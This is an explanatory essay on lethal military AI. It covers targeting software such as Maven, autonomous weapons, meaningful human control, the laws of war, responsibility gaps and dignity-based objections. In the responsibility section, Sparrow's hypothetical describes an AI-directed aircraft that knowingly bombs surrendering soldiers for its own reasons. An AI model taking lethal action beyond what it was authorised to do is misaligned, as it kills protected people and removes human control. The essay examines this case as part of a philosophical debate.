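# Human control over lethal military AI and the case against rejecting military AI outright

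## What lethal military AI is and the three positions on its use

Lethal military AI is artificial intelligence that selects, recommends or attacks targets in operations that may kill people. Military AI also includes systems for logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, according to *Frequently asked questions*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross. During the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used a program called Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as its forces could manage before they had it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

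People disagree about whether armed forces should use such systems, and on what terms. Some want militaries to reject them. Others want to automate much of command because they think people are too slow. A third group accepts AI in war if people keep meaningful control over lethal force, which roughly means having enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to judge it and answer for it. Much of the disagreement depends on what the machine does and at what point, so it helps to begin with a single attack.

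### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher on the back of a truck. The US Air Force breaks such an attack into six steps, which Air & Space Forces Magazine lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. People decide whether and how to attack in the "target" step, and the "engage" step is the strike.

The first step in targeting is finding possible targets. Drones and satellites record far more video than analysts can watch, so computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, scan it first. Maven marks each possible target with a yellow box on the analyst's screen. Other software looks for people rather than objects such as trucks. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that such software can suggest someone as a target because data on that person's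 habits and movements resemble data on existing suspects. The error to fear may then be a false inference about the person's life rather than a misread image, as with a truck, and reviewing the video will not necessarily reveal it.

Fixing the launcher means establishing where it is at a given moment, and tracking it means keeping that location current as it moves. Both depend largely on combining data from sensors. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the software brings such feeds together on one map. People can be located and tracked through their phones. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen target is at a particular place.

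Someone then has to decide whether the truck is a lawful target, whether it is worth a missile, and which missile to use. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft and weapons, and lets the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) notes that such software may also estimate the harm to civilians. In late 2024, Maven added Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use the two together to list targets by category, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

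The user can pick an aircraft, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Alternatively, the weapon may make the final target selection. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with a mode that compares its camera images with the features of target types it has learned beforehand. People define in advance what counts as a launcher, and the bomb then identifies an object that fits. Assessment is the last step, in which sensors inspect the wreck, software analyses the damage reports, and the launcher is either taken off the target list or put back on it.

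In NATO's procedure for planned attacks on targets known in advance, political leaders first define which sets of targets staff may consider. Staff then locate and describe candidates, check the intelligence and confirm that each is a lawful objective. Commanders rank the remaining candidates, and the attacking crew must still positively identify the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds AI or other computer tools in use from discovery through to execution, though no existing system automates the whole process. The decision to kill therefore doesn't happen at a single moment, and software can shape it days before the attack by determining which possible targets people examine.

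### Two kinds of system and a blurred line

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense and the Red Cross both define it in nearly those words. Such a weapon does not have to contain AI. The Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, fits the definition, and some writers also count landmines. People set a target profile in advance, and the weapon searches for things that match it.

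In September 2026, the chair of the United Nations expert talks on these weapons addressed on record whether setting a target profile amounts to selecting the target. According to the chair, attackers choose the target if they have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to strike, the system still counts as autonomous.

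A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. If it mistakes a delivery truck for a launcher, nobody is harmed until a person believes the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake will attack the truck unless something stops it.

That safeguard depends on the person's chance of catching the error. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a user who relies too heavily on the software may become a "passive approver" of its recommendations. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. An officer might receive a list of forty targets, be unable to see the intelligence behind them, and approve them all. The officer would formally have decided on each attack, but the machine would in effect have selected the targets. This is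 more likely when there are many targets to review. A thousand strikes in a day is one about every 86 seconds, although many teams presumably worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target.

The same equipment can also fall on either side of the line between decision support and autonomous weapons. In manual mode, the operator of the American Patriot air-defense system fires at targets that the system has detected and selected; in auto-fire mode, the system fires by itself. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, citing company representatives, that Palantir, which builds Maven's software, can automate parts of its platform to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects everything from sensor to weapon. Whether that is decision support or something close to an autonomous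 weapon depends on what the approval involves, so a description of the software is not enough to classify it.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand classifies systems by the human's role. With a person *in* the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a person *on* the loop, the system attacks without approval, but someone can stop it. With people *out* of the loop, no one can approve or stop attacks once the system is running.

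This classification describes fairly well where a human can intervene, but it is a poor guide to the quality of control because it leaves out what the person knows, how long they have to decide and whether they can really refuse. An operator with ten seconds, a blurred image and an impatient superior is in the loop. A naval officer is out of the loop after launching a weapon like Israel's Harpy, which circles an area until it detects a hostile radar and then dives on it. But if the officer first confirmed that the stretch of sea held only enemy warships, the officer has arguably judged the attack better than the operator.

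Talk of "control" can mean just as little. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) observes that some people think meaningful human control requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises some control by writing targeting code long before the battle. He thinks neither a checklist nor "a kill-switch that you'll never touch" is enough.

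Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which governs American policy, also does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*), though officials often talk as if it did. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open the hard question of which levels are appropriate.

### What the laws of war require

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. Three of its duties recur in arguments about targeting.

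Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. The attacker may strike the rocket launcher but not an ice-cream van, even if the two look alike from above. Proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Destroying one damaged launcher would hardly justify bringing down the full apartment block beside it. Precautions are the duty to take feasible care in checking the target and in choosing the weapon and the timing. If the launcher will leave town within the hour, and the attacker loses nothing by waiting, the attacker should wait.

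Verifying a target means checking the particular object to be attacked. Knowing that rocket launchers are generally lawful targets does not establish that the object on the screen is one. This requirement is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. The operator of a Harpy can study the area and approve the list of radar signatures, but at launch the operator does not yet have a particular radar to verify. The Red Cross concludes that users must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon may carry out will be lawful, which would limit such weapons to narrow tasks and places. Sari replies that the duty to verify targets continues after launch, and that the machine must then do part of the checking.

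On 28 February 2026 US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Press reports have discussed AI in connection with the bombing, but four and a half months later the Department of Defense had issued no official statement, according to Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. A school is ordinarily a civilian object, so the legal questions are what the attackers believed the building was and what they did to check. Those questions arise whether or not software proposed the target.

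### Objections in principle and objections to present machines

Critics of lethal military AI make two kinds of objection, and mixing them causes much confusion. A *contingent* objection depends on present facts and could stop applying if those facts changed. For example, a critic might object that a system's software mistakes vans for launchers, but better software might not make that mistake. A critic with an *in-principle* objection would still object to a flawless system, for example because they believe no machine should ever decide that a human being dies.

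An objection based on unreliability can justify testing, limits, and perhaps a moratorium until engineers fix the fault. It can justify a permanent ban only if the fault is permanent. An objection in principle can justify a permanent ban, but whoever makes it has to explain why it should prevail where the machine would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

Some objections are hard to classify. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects that decision support brings automation bias, that machine-learning systems are opaque, and that statistical inference replaces the qualitative judgments the law demands. Training and better design might reduce the bias and opacity. The objection about judgment seems more like a matter of principle, because if a person must weigh lives against military advantage, more accurate statistics would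 not meet that requirement.

### The three positions

*Outright rejection* is the position that using AI weapons is unethical and that militaries should not use them at all. A wider form rejects all military AI, including its use in logistics and intelligence work. The Google employees' protests against the company's military AI work, which led it to leave Project Maven in 2018, were closer to this wider form than most diplomatic proposals are. A much narrower form rejects only certain weapons. In a working paper presented to the UN talks, the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for a "prohibition against autonomous weapon systems designed or used to target humans directly" and would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature.

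*Command automation* means letting AI make decisions that commanders now make, such as which targets to attack, when and with what. Supporters argue first that if the enemy's machines can act in seconds, a force that waits for its officers will lose. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* quotes Brigadier General John Cogbill of US Central Command on the value of speed: "Shortening kill chains is universally good." (A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) He was speaking of software in which operators still approve or disapprove targets, so the remark does not commit him to removing them. Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese arms company Norinco, went further in 2018: "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." This is a prediction and doesn't show whether he welcomed the change.

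Supporters of *meaningful human control* accept AI in targeting on the condition that people keep real authority over lethal force. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He also praised AI tools in the post for turning work of hours or even days into seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets a stricter test in a submission to the UN, accepting such tools only if they "support, rather than hinder or replace, human decision-making". An officer who approved forty targets without examining them would fail the ICRC's test, even though a human had made the final decision, as Cooper requires.

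Most campaigners for a ban belong in more than one of these camps. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the best-known coalition, urges states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, not on every military use of AI. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November states agreed only to more talks, without settling whether any outcome would bind them. Human Rights Watch also criticizes decision support, but mainly because it fears states will settle for less human judgment. One can consistently reject weapons that pick out people to kill and accept software that helps an analyst find a rocket launcher, provided the analyst can check it. Even a successful argument against rejecting all military AI therefore does not refute most of the ban campaign's case.

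## Who is responsible when a machine selects the target

If a soldier shoots prisoners, a court can try the soldier. When a machine selects the target, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for a death, even though someone ought to be. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which discusses machines in general rather than weapons.

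Matthias argues that people can be held responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. An operating manual passes this control from manufacturer to operator by describing how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This division of responsibility fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. No operator gave a wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the elevator would learn.

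### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for fighters. It has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing will frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should charge instead, and finds no good answer. Set out in steps, his argument runs:

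1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, so armies may not use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.
2. Once a weapon really chooses its own targets, its programmers cannot fairly answer for its choices.
3. The officer who sent it cannot fairly answer for them either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. There is nobody else.
6. So armies may not use such weapons.

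Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that we owe it to our enemies to hold someone responsible for killing them. If nobody is responsible, he says, we treat the dead "like vermin" and cannot tell their families who killed them and why, which the families are entitled to know. He adds that courts cannot enforce the laws of war if they cannot identify the people who broke them. He allows for accidents and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to say who is responsible.

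Sparrow would blame the programmers if they were careless. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither foresaw nor wanted, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies would rather blame the officer who gave the orders, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for a weapon that really chooses its targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. He thinks blaming the machine makes sense only if punishing it does, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that could move us to sympathy. A machine with that capacity would be a moral person, and sending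 it to die would be no better than sending a soldier.

Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, counts this among the most popular in-principle arguments against autonomous weapons. It depends on how much autonomy the machine has, not on how often it errs, and Sparrow grants that the weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The SPICE-250 bomb, which only looks for preset target types, also has no reasons of its own. If it hits an ice-cream van, we can ask the ordinary questions about who built, tested and released it. Language models can compare options and plan, which brings them closer to the machine in Sparrow's example and makes his question less hypothetical than it was.

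### Deaths without a culprit

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the idea that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. Their first example is a bridge, which engineers build to a standard that specifies the loads, temperatures and earthquakes it must withstand. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough was better spent elsewhere.

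They treat a weapon the same way. Public authorities must set a standard for how reliably it attacks only combatants, engineers must build to that standard, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who neglects their part is blameworthy for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part, the weapon might still attack, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be blameworthy for the non-combatants' deaths.

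Simpson and Müller take seriously the objection that this seems to allow an army to kill civilians at a fixed rate. The civilians did not agree to the risk, and the army imposes it partly to keep its own soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller reply that without the machines, civilians would face human soldiers, who also kill people unjustly. If the machines lower the civilians' chance of an unjust death, the civilians gain too, just as villagers gain from a dam that could burst but is less likely to drown them than the floods it holds back. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the machines endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the danger be as low as the technology allows.

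This is a strong reply to the demand that every death have a culprit, since no army meets that demand now. It is a weaker defence of any particular weapon. If a government goes to war more readily when it risks no soldiers, the civilians might otherwise have had peace. One bombing cannot show whether a weapon meets its standard, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show whether a malaria drug is acceptably safe. An army has to investigate and count the civilians its weapons kill before it can use this defence. Citing a failure rate also doesn't fully answer Sparrow's example, in which the machine recognized the surrender and bombed anyway, because we would hardly excuse an army for keeping a soldier who massacred prisoners, even if he did so rarely.

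Their account is a stronger objection to the fifth premise. Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine, but officials also license a weapon and politicians authorize its use. Either may be at fault when the programmer, commander and machine are not.

### The officer who sends it

Much of the dispute is about whether the commander is responsible. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders do not control, but who understand too little to deserve punishment. Simpson and Müller think the comparison instead shows that commanders are responsible. They argue that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for killings by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in northern Uganda and neighbouring countries. They add that handing even a legitimate task to someone not yet competent is negligent,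 like giving a learner driver the keys and staying at home.

They are right that Kony is to blame, but the reason is that nobody should arm children. By the same reasoning, an officer is to blame for sending out a machine that is unfit for the task, which is a reason not to send it. The comparison doesn't help us decide whom to blame when a well-tested machine, which the officer had every reason to trust, kills someone it should not.

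Dogs are a better guide to that case. An owner who trains a dog to attack and lets it loose in a park is to blame for the bites. If a dog with no history of biting suddenly attacks a child, many legal systems still make the owner pay damages, though few people would call the owner wicked. By contrast, a soldier who disobeys a lawful order and shoots a prisoner carries most of the blame, and the commander is responsible for the order and the supervision. If a machine replaces the soldier, it is unclear who takes on the soldier's share of the blame.

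Some of Sparrow's critics concede that the commander does not control which target the weapon strikes, but argue that the commander controls the risk of deploying it and must account for taking that risk. Suppose an officer orders a drone to patrol a region and attack lawful targets, then loses contact with it. The officer has not chosen any of the vehicles it destroys, but it would have destroyed nothing without the order, and the officer gave that order knowing the drone might hit vehicles that were not lawful targets. The officer must explain that decision, just as a coastguard officer who sends a lifeboat into a storm must explain doing so if the crew drowns, even if the decision was sound.

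This gives the family of the person killed someone to question, but not necessarily someone to blame, because the risk may have been reasonable. It closes the responsibility gap if Sparrow's first premise requires only that a person with authority over the attack explain the death, since the officer can do that. If the premise requires someone to be guilty, the gap will sometimes remain, as it does with artillery.

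Several recent writers side with these critics. Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible if their decision to use it ends badly, and that designers, manufacturers and operators with the same knowledge share the responsibility. He also notes that a weapon need not keep learning during a mission. Preventing such learning would remove some of the unpredictability that worried Matthias. Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it, though the second claim is harder to accept than the first.

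### Criminal guilt, state responsibility and compensation

Criminal courts apply stricter tests than those for moral blame. An officer who orders an attack on prisoners is directly guilty of that crime. A separate doctrine, command responsibility, makes commanders criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and who failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

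Almost every part of the doctrine of command responsibility is awkward to apply when the subordinate is a machine. The doctrine presupposes a crime, which normally requires a guilty mind, and a machine has none. A commander also cannot punish a machine. The doctrine further depends on what the commander knew. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, discuss the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander tried by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial judges read the tribunal's rule as covering what he should have known. The appeal judges rejected that reading because it set a negligence standard, and required that information actually available to him had put him on notice of the crimes.

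A weapon that acts in seconds may give no such notice before it does harm. The Rome Statute's wording is broader, so a prosecutor could argue that test results should have alerted the commander. But Malik and colleagues warn that the Blaškić judges found general knowledge of a risk inadequate. Notice is easier to prove when the weapon has already caused an unlawful attack. An officer who learns that a drone has bombed surrendering troops, and launches the same model the next day, can hardly plead ignorance.

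*Warfare* (2026) raises the practical worry that criminal law loses its power to make people use the weapon responsibly if the machine's lack of criminal intent blocks prosecution. Armed forces can still act against an officer without a conviction. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship is in a negligent collision. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, because she is responsible for the ship even when someone else has the watch.

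It is harder for states to avoid responsibility. International law treats the acts of a state's armed forces as the state's own, and Malik and colleagues conclude that it does not matter who or what carried them out. A claimant must still show that the act broke a rule, and an honest mistake made after careful checks may not have broken one. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state, rather than an individual, responsible for such harm. Someone can owe compensation even without being guilty of anything. In Simpson and Müller's example, a company may be right to sell a malaria drug that harms a few of its users, and still owe those users money.

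A responsibility gap would therefore mainly affect moral blame and criminal conviction. The state could still be liable, and the victims' families could still receive money. Sparrow wants a person to answer for the decision to kill, so compensation from the state would hardly satisfy him.

Secrecy is a different problem from having no one to blame, though the public may not notice the difference, because official silence like that over the school in Minab can hide either a guilty person or the absence of one. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists the failure of public institutions to explain themselves as a separate gap. AI might help here. Filler points out that a system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, and Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, claims that autonomous weapons increase our ability to hold humans accountable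 for war crimes. But such a record is only evidence, so someone still has to release it and someone has to answer for having acted on the system's output.

### The nearest human

The wrong person often gets the blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

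One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made errors, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe they knew was troublesome.

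Sparrow foresaw a military version, in which a pilot's computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He asks whether we can still blame the pilot if the computer was wrong. A 2026 essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines a commander with ninety seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI model has proposed with a confidence of 0.94. The commander neither built nor reviewed the model and cannot fully audit it, and no published Australian doctrine sets the standard for judging the decision. If such a strike killed a family, investigators would immediately find the commander's name on the authorization, but would have more trouble identifying the people who trained the model and chose to buy it.

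Filler thinks senior leaders can benefit from this. They claim to have known too little about the system, and the operator is held accountable instead, which he calls a "moral car wash". Putting a human in the loop therefore does not settle who is responsible, and it makes matters worse if the operator is there mainly to take the blame. Holding an operator responsible who could not have known better, or could not have refused, is a poor answer to Sparrow.

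### A ban or a duty to assign responsibility

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing voluntarily accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. This at least puts the burden on someone senior, and a general who has to sign may ask harder questions about testing. But it is an odd account of guilt, because a woman who offers to serve her brother's prison sentence for burglary does not become guilty of the burglary. And if superiors order a junior officer to sign, the officer has not really accepted responsibility.

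It seems better to assign duties in advance than to assign blame afterward. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes a gap in "active responsibility", where no human is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent harm. An army can close this gap before using a weapon by dividing the duties. One official certifies the tests and states the conditions they cover, the commander decides whether the day's operation falls within those conditions, and someone else is responsible for investigating wrongful deaths and has the power to withdraw the weapon. After a wrongful death, investigators can ask which of them failed. The Cove's essay proposes similar steps for individual units, including a second authority for riskier AI-recommended strikes and a record, for review, of the model and its confidence.

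According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN talks take place, have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. This general principle still leaves much unsettled, as the example of the Australian commander at 2:47 shows.

Filler argues that any accountability gap AI creates results from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice. He opposes prohibiting military AI and thinks that refusing to use it can itself be culpable. In his view, a commander who shuns AI that could reasonably spare civilians accepts avoidable harm in order to feel innocent. This charge depends on evidence that the AI would in fact spare them. Miller also doubts that there is a gap in moral responsibility, but he would still prohibit weapons with humans out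 of the loop, in large part because he thinks only humans can understand moral principles and comply with them as such. The case for a ban therefore doesn't depend on a responsibility gap, and objections from human dignity would apply even if someone answered for every death.

Sparrow's argument supports the condition that an army should launch an autonomous weapon only if it can first say who judged the weapon fit for that operation and who had the authority to refuse. For example, a weapon would fail this condition if it kept learning in the field until the tests its commander relied on no longer described it. On its own, the argument does not support rejecting all military AI, or even most present autonomous weapons, because people still choose what those weapons look for and where.

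## Whether being killed by a machine is a wrong in itself

Someone can accept that an officer answers for every death an autonomous weapon causes and still think it wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill. To isolate this objection, suppose an autonomous weapon never makes a mistake. It attacks only lawful targets, recognizes surrender, and never causes excessive harm to civilians. It kills an enemy sniper whom a human soldier in its place could lawfully have shot. Has the army wronged the sniper by leaving the choice to a machine?

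No such weapon exists, but anyone who thinks the army has wronged the sniper is making an in-principle objection. Different philosophers have explained the wrong in terms of the victim's dignity, the killer's reasons, and the respect that enemies owe each other.

### A life that nobody weighed

The best-known objection is that killing people without considering whether they should die violates their dignity. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on autonomous weapons to the UN Human Rights Council. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, adding that taking any human life deserves at least "some deliberation". Human Rights Watch similarly objects that the weapons would rely on algorithms that "reduce people to data points".

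Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, develops the idea into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may take lives only if someone has made an informed and considered decision about those lives.
2. Only a responsible human being can make such a decision, because it requires interpreting the law and weighing lives against military aims.
3. Commanders may pass on the authority to kill only to someone who can make that decision.
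4. So an army may not let a machine start a lethal attack by itself, however accurate the machine is.

Asaro supports the second premise with the example of civilians who join in the fighting. An army may attack them while they do so. The test in Red Cross guidance is whether the civilian's act is likely to do enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and Asaro thinks telling which requires an understanding of people that no fixed set of rules supplies. He also compares killing in war with a trial. He argues that we should not let a program convict defendants even if it made fewer mistakes than a jury, because defendants are entitled to have people consider how the rules apply to them.

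The comparison with a trial does not fit the sniper well. No army gives enemy snipers a hearing, and the law allows the other side to kill them because they are combatants, whatever they have done personally. The comparison fits better when software picks out a man because his phone records and movements resemble a militant's. That man's conduct is in question, and he might have an innocent explanation.

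In the sniper's case, the machine's decision is also already correct, so a human reviewer could only confirm it or get it wrong. Asaro accepts this. He holds that a person should review any automated process before it kills, even one measurably better than people, and that an army with such a machine should use it to advise soldiers. The review must then matter for its own sake. Many people feel this way about lesser decisions. An employee fired by automatic email may agree that the dismissal was justified and still think that somebody should have considered the case.

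The usual reply is that armies already kill people whom nobody has considered. Gunners shell positions they cannot see, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If being killed by the machine wrongs the sniper, being killed by a shell or a mine seems to wrong the victim too.

Critics can accept that the dignity argument also applies to mines. Asaro lists mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons, and most states have joined a treaty banning the anti-personnel kind. Critics can answer that artillery is different because someone decided to attack those people at that place and time. Asaro asks for a human decision in each use of force, and a forward observer who sees an enemy battery and calls for fire would meet that requirement. But a naval officer who checks the area before launching a Harpy would arguably meet it too. The dignity argument is much stronger against a weapon that searches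 a wide area for days, because the officer who launches it cannot know who will be there.

The argument also applies to some attacks that a person approves, such as those on the forty targets that an officer passes without examining them. Asaro writes that someone who must decide without enough time or information "may be no better than an automaton". If the wrong is the absence of judgment, a decision-support system can cause it too.

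In another reply, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that the case against autonomous weapons assumes an idealized soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly, whereas bias, fear and exhaustion distort the judgment of real soldiers. A frightened guard who shoots a driver at a checkpoint may have deliberated for half a second. A soldier who kills because he hates the victim's people has arguably insulted the victim more than an indifferent machine would. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among those who criticize the reliance on dignity in this debate.

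Asaro answers that the allowances we make for people under stress should not become the standard. The hateful soldier has failed to do something he could have done, and his army can train or punish him. Asaro adds that remotely operated weapons already remove the operator from danger, and so from much of the fear, without handing the decision to a machine. This is a good answer where the radio link works, but it is less helpful when an enemy jams the link or a fight lasts seconds.

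Soldiers can also spare people they may lawfully kill. In his First World War memoir, *Goodbye to All That*, Robert Graves recalls looking through a telescopic sight and seeing a German soldier bathing behind the lines. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The faultless machine would not have felt Graves's reluctance, but that reluctance did not save the man.

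### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules for a machine to follow, since it takes judgment to see when a rule applies and when it has an exception. If so, engineers cannot build a morally faultless machine by programming rules into it. But this is a reason to expect machines to make moral mistakes, so it does not explain what would be wrong with a machine that made none. The objection is also weaker against systems that learn from examples than against those that follow written rules.

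Their other objection does apply to the faultless machine. A sociopath might join the army, obey every rule of war and kill only lawful targets, yet be unmoved by any moral reason for killing or sparing anyone. A racist whose country is fighting a just war might enlist because he wants to kill people of the enemy's race, and also keep to the rules. Most of us would be disturbed by an army that recruited such men as a matter of policy. Purves and colleagues conclude that it matters why a person kills, as well as whom, and they connect this with the old requirement that a just war be waged with the right intention. They argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all, so sending it to kill is like sending the sociopath.

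They were thinking of machines with narrow abilities that could not hold a convincing conversation. Language models can now write out moral reasons for a choice, but this does not establish that they act for those reasons. Purves and colleagues draw on accounts of action in which acting for a reason requires something like a belief, or at least having a consideration in mind. Philosophers of mind have not settled whether any AI system does this, and the objection depends on the answer.

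The example of the sociopath is less persuasive than it first seems. Part of our unease about him surely comes from expecting him to do something terrible when nobody is watching. We find it hard to set that fear aside even when a philosopher asks us to, and the faultless machine gives us no reason for it. Armies also accept people who fight for pay or because the state conscripted them, and ask mainly that they follow the rules.

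The argument made by Purves and colleagues also depends on whose reasons count. If an autonomous weapon is only a tool, like a bullet, then the reasons that matter are those of the officer who launched it, and they may be excellent. The argument therefore works only if the weapon is enough of an agent to choose its victims but not enough of one to have reasons for its choice. That position is narrow but not absurd, since many people would object to an officer who tossed a coin, which has no reasons either, to decide which of two enemy soldiers to kill.

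Purves and colleagues accept that this position has an odd consequence for mines. A mine that could distinguish soldiers from children would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the selective mine chooses whom to kill. They reply that the selective mine could still be the better weapon, since it would spare the children. Other reasons can outweigh their objection to autonomous weapons, and they say that making far fewer mistakes than human soldiers might be enough. The objection therefore counts against using the faultless machine, but it probably could not justify forbidding it if the alternative was human soldiers who would kill more civilians.

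### Respect between enemies

Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), looks for the wrong in the relationship between the person who kills and the person who dies. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that, even in war, whatever we do to people intentionally must be "aimed at" them as subjects, and that they should be able to recognize it as directed at them. A soldier who shoots at an enemy because that enemy is shooting at him treats the enemy as a person who is doing something, whereas a soldier who tortures the enemy's child to make the enemy surrender does not treat the child that way.

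Sparrow asks whether this relationship survives when a machine chooses the target. At first it seems not to, because in a sense nobody has decided that this particular person should die. But he challenges this reasoning by comparing autonomous weapons with older ones. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates is unlikely to know who is there. Nobody could know who a mine will kill, because that isn't settled until someone steps on it. If these weapons allow for respect between enemies, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon could not, provided we treat it as the means by which an officer kills.

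He notes, though, that the more defenders of autonomous weapons praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions by itself, the harder it becomes for them to describe it as a tool that merely carries out the officer's intention.

Sparrow's final argument relies on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Whether an act expresses contempt depends partly on what people understand it to mean. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses deep disrespect for the value of that person's life. If so, the officer who launches the weapon does have a relationship with the sniper, though a disrespectful one.

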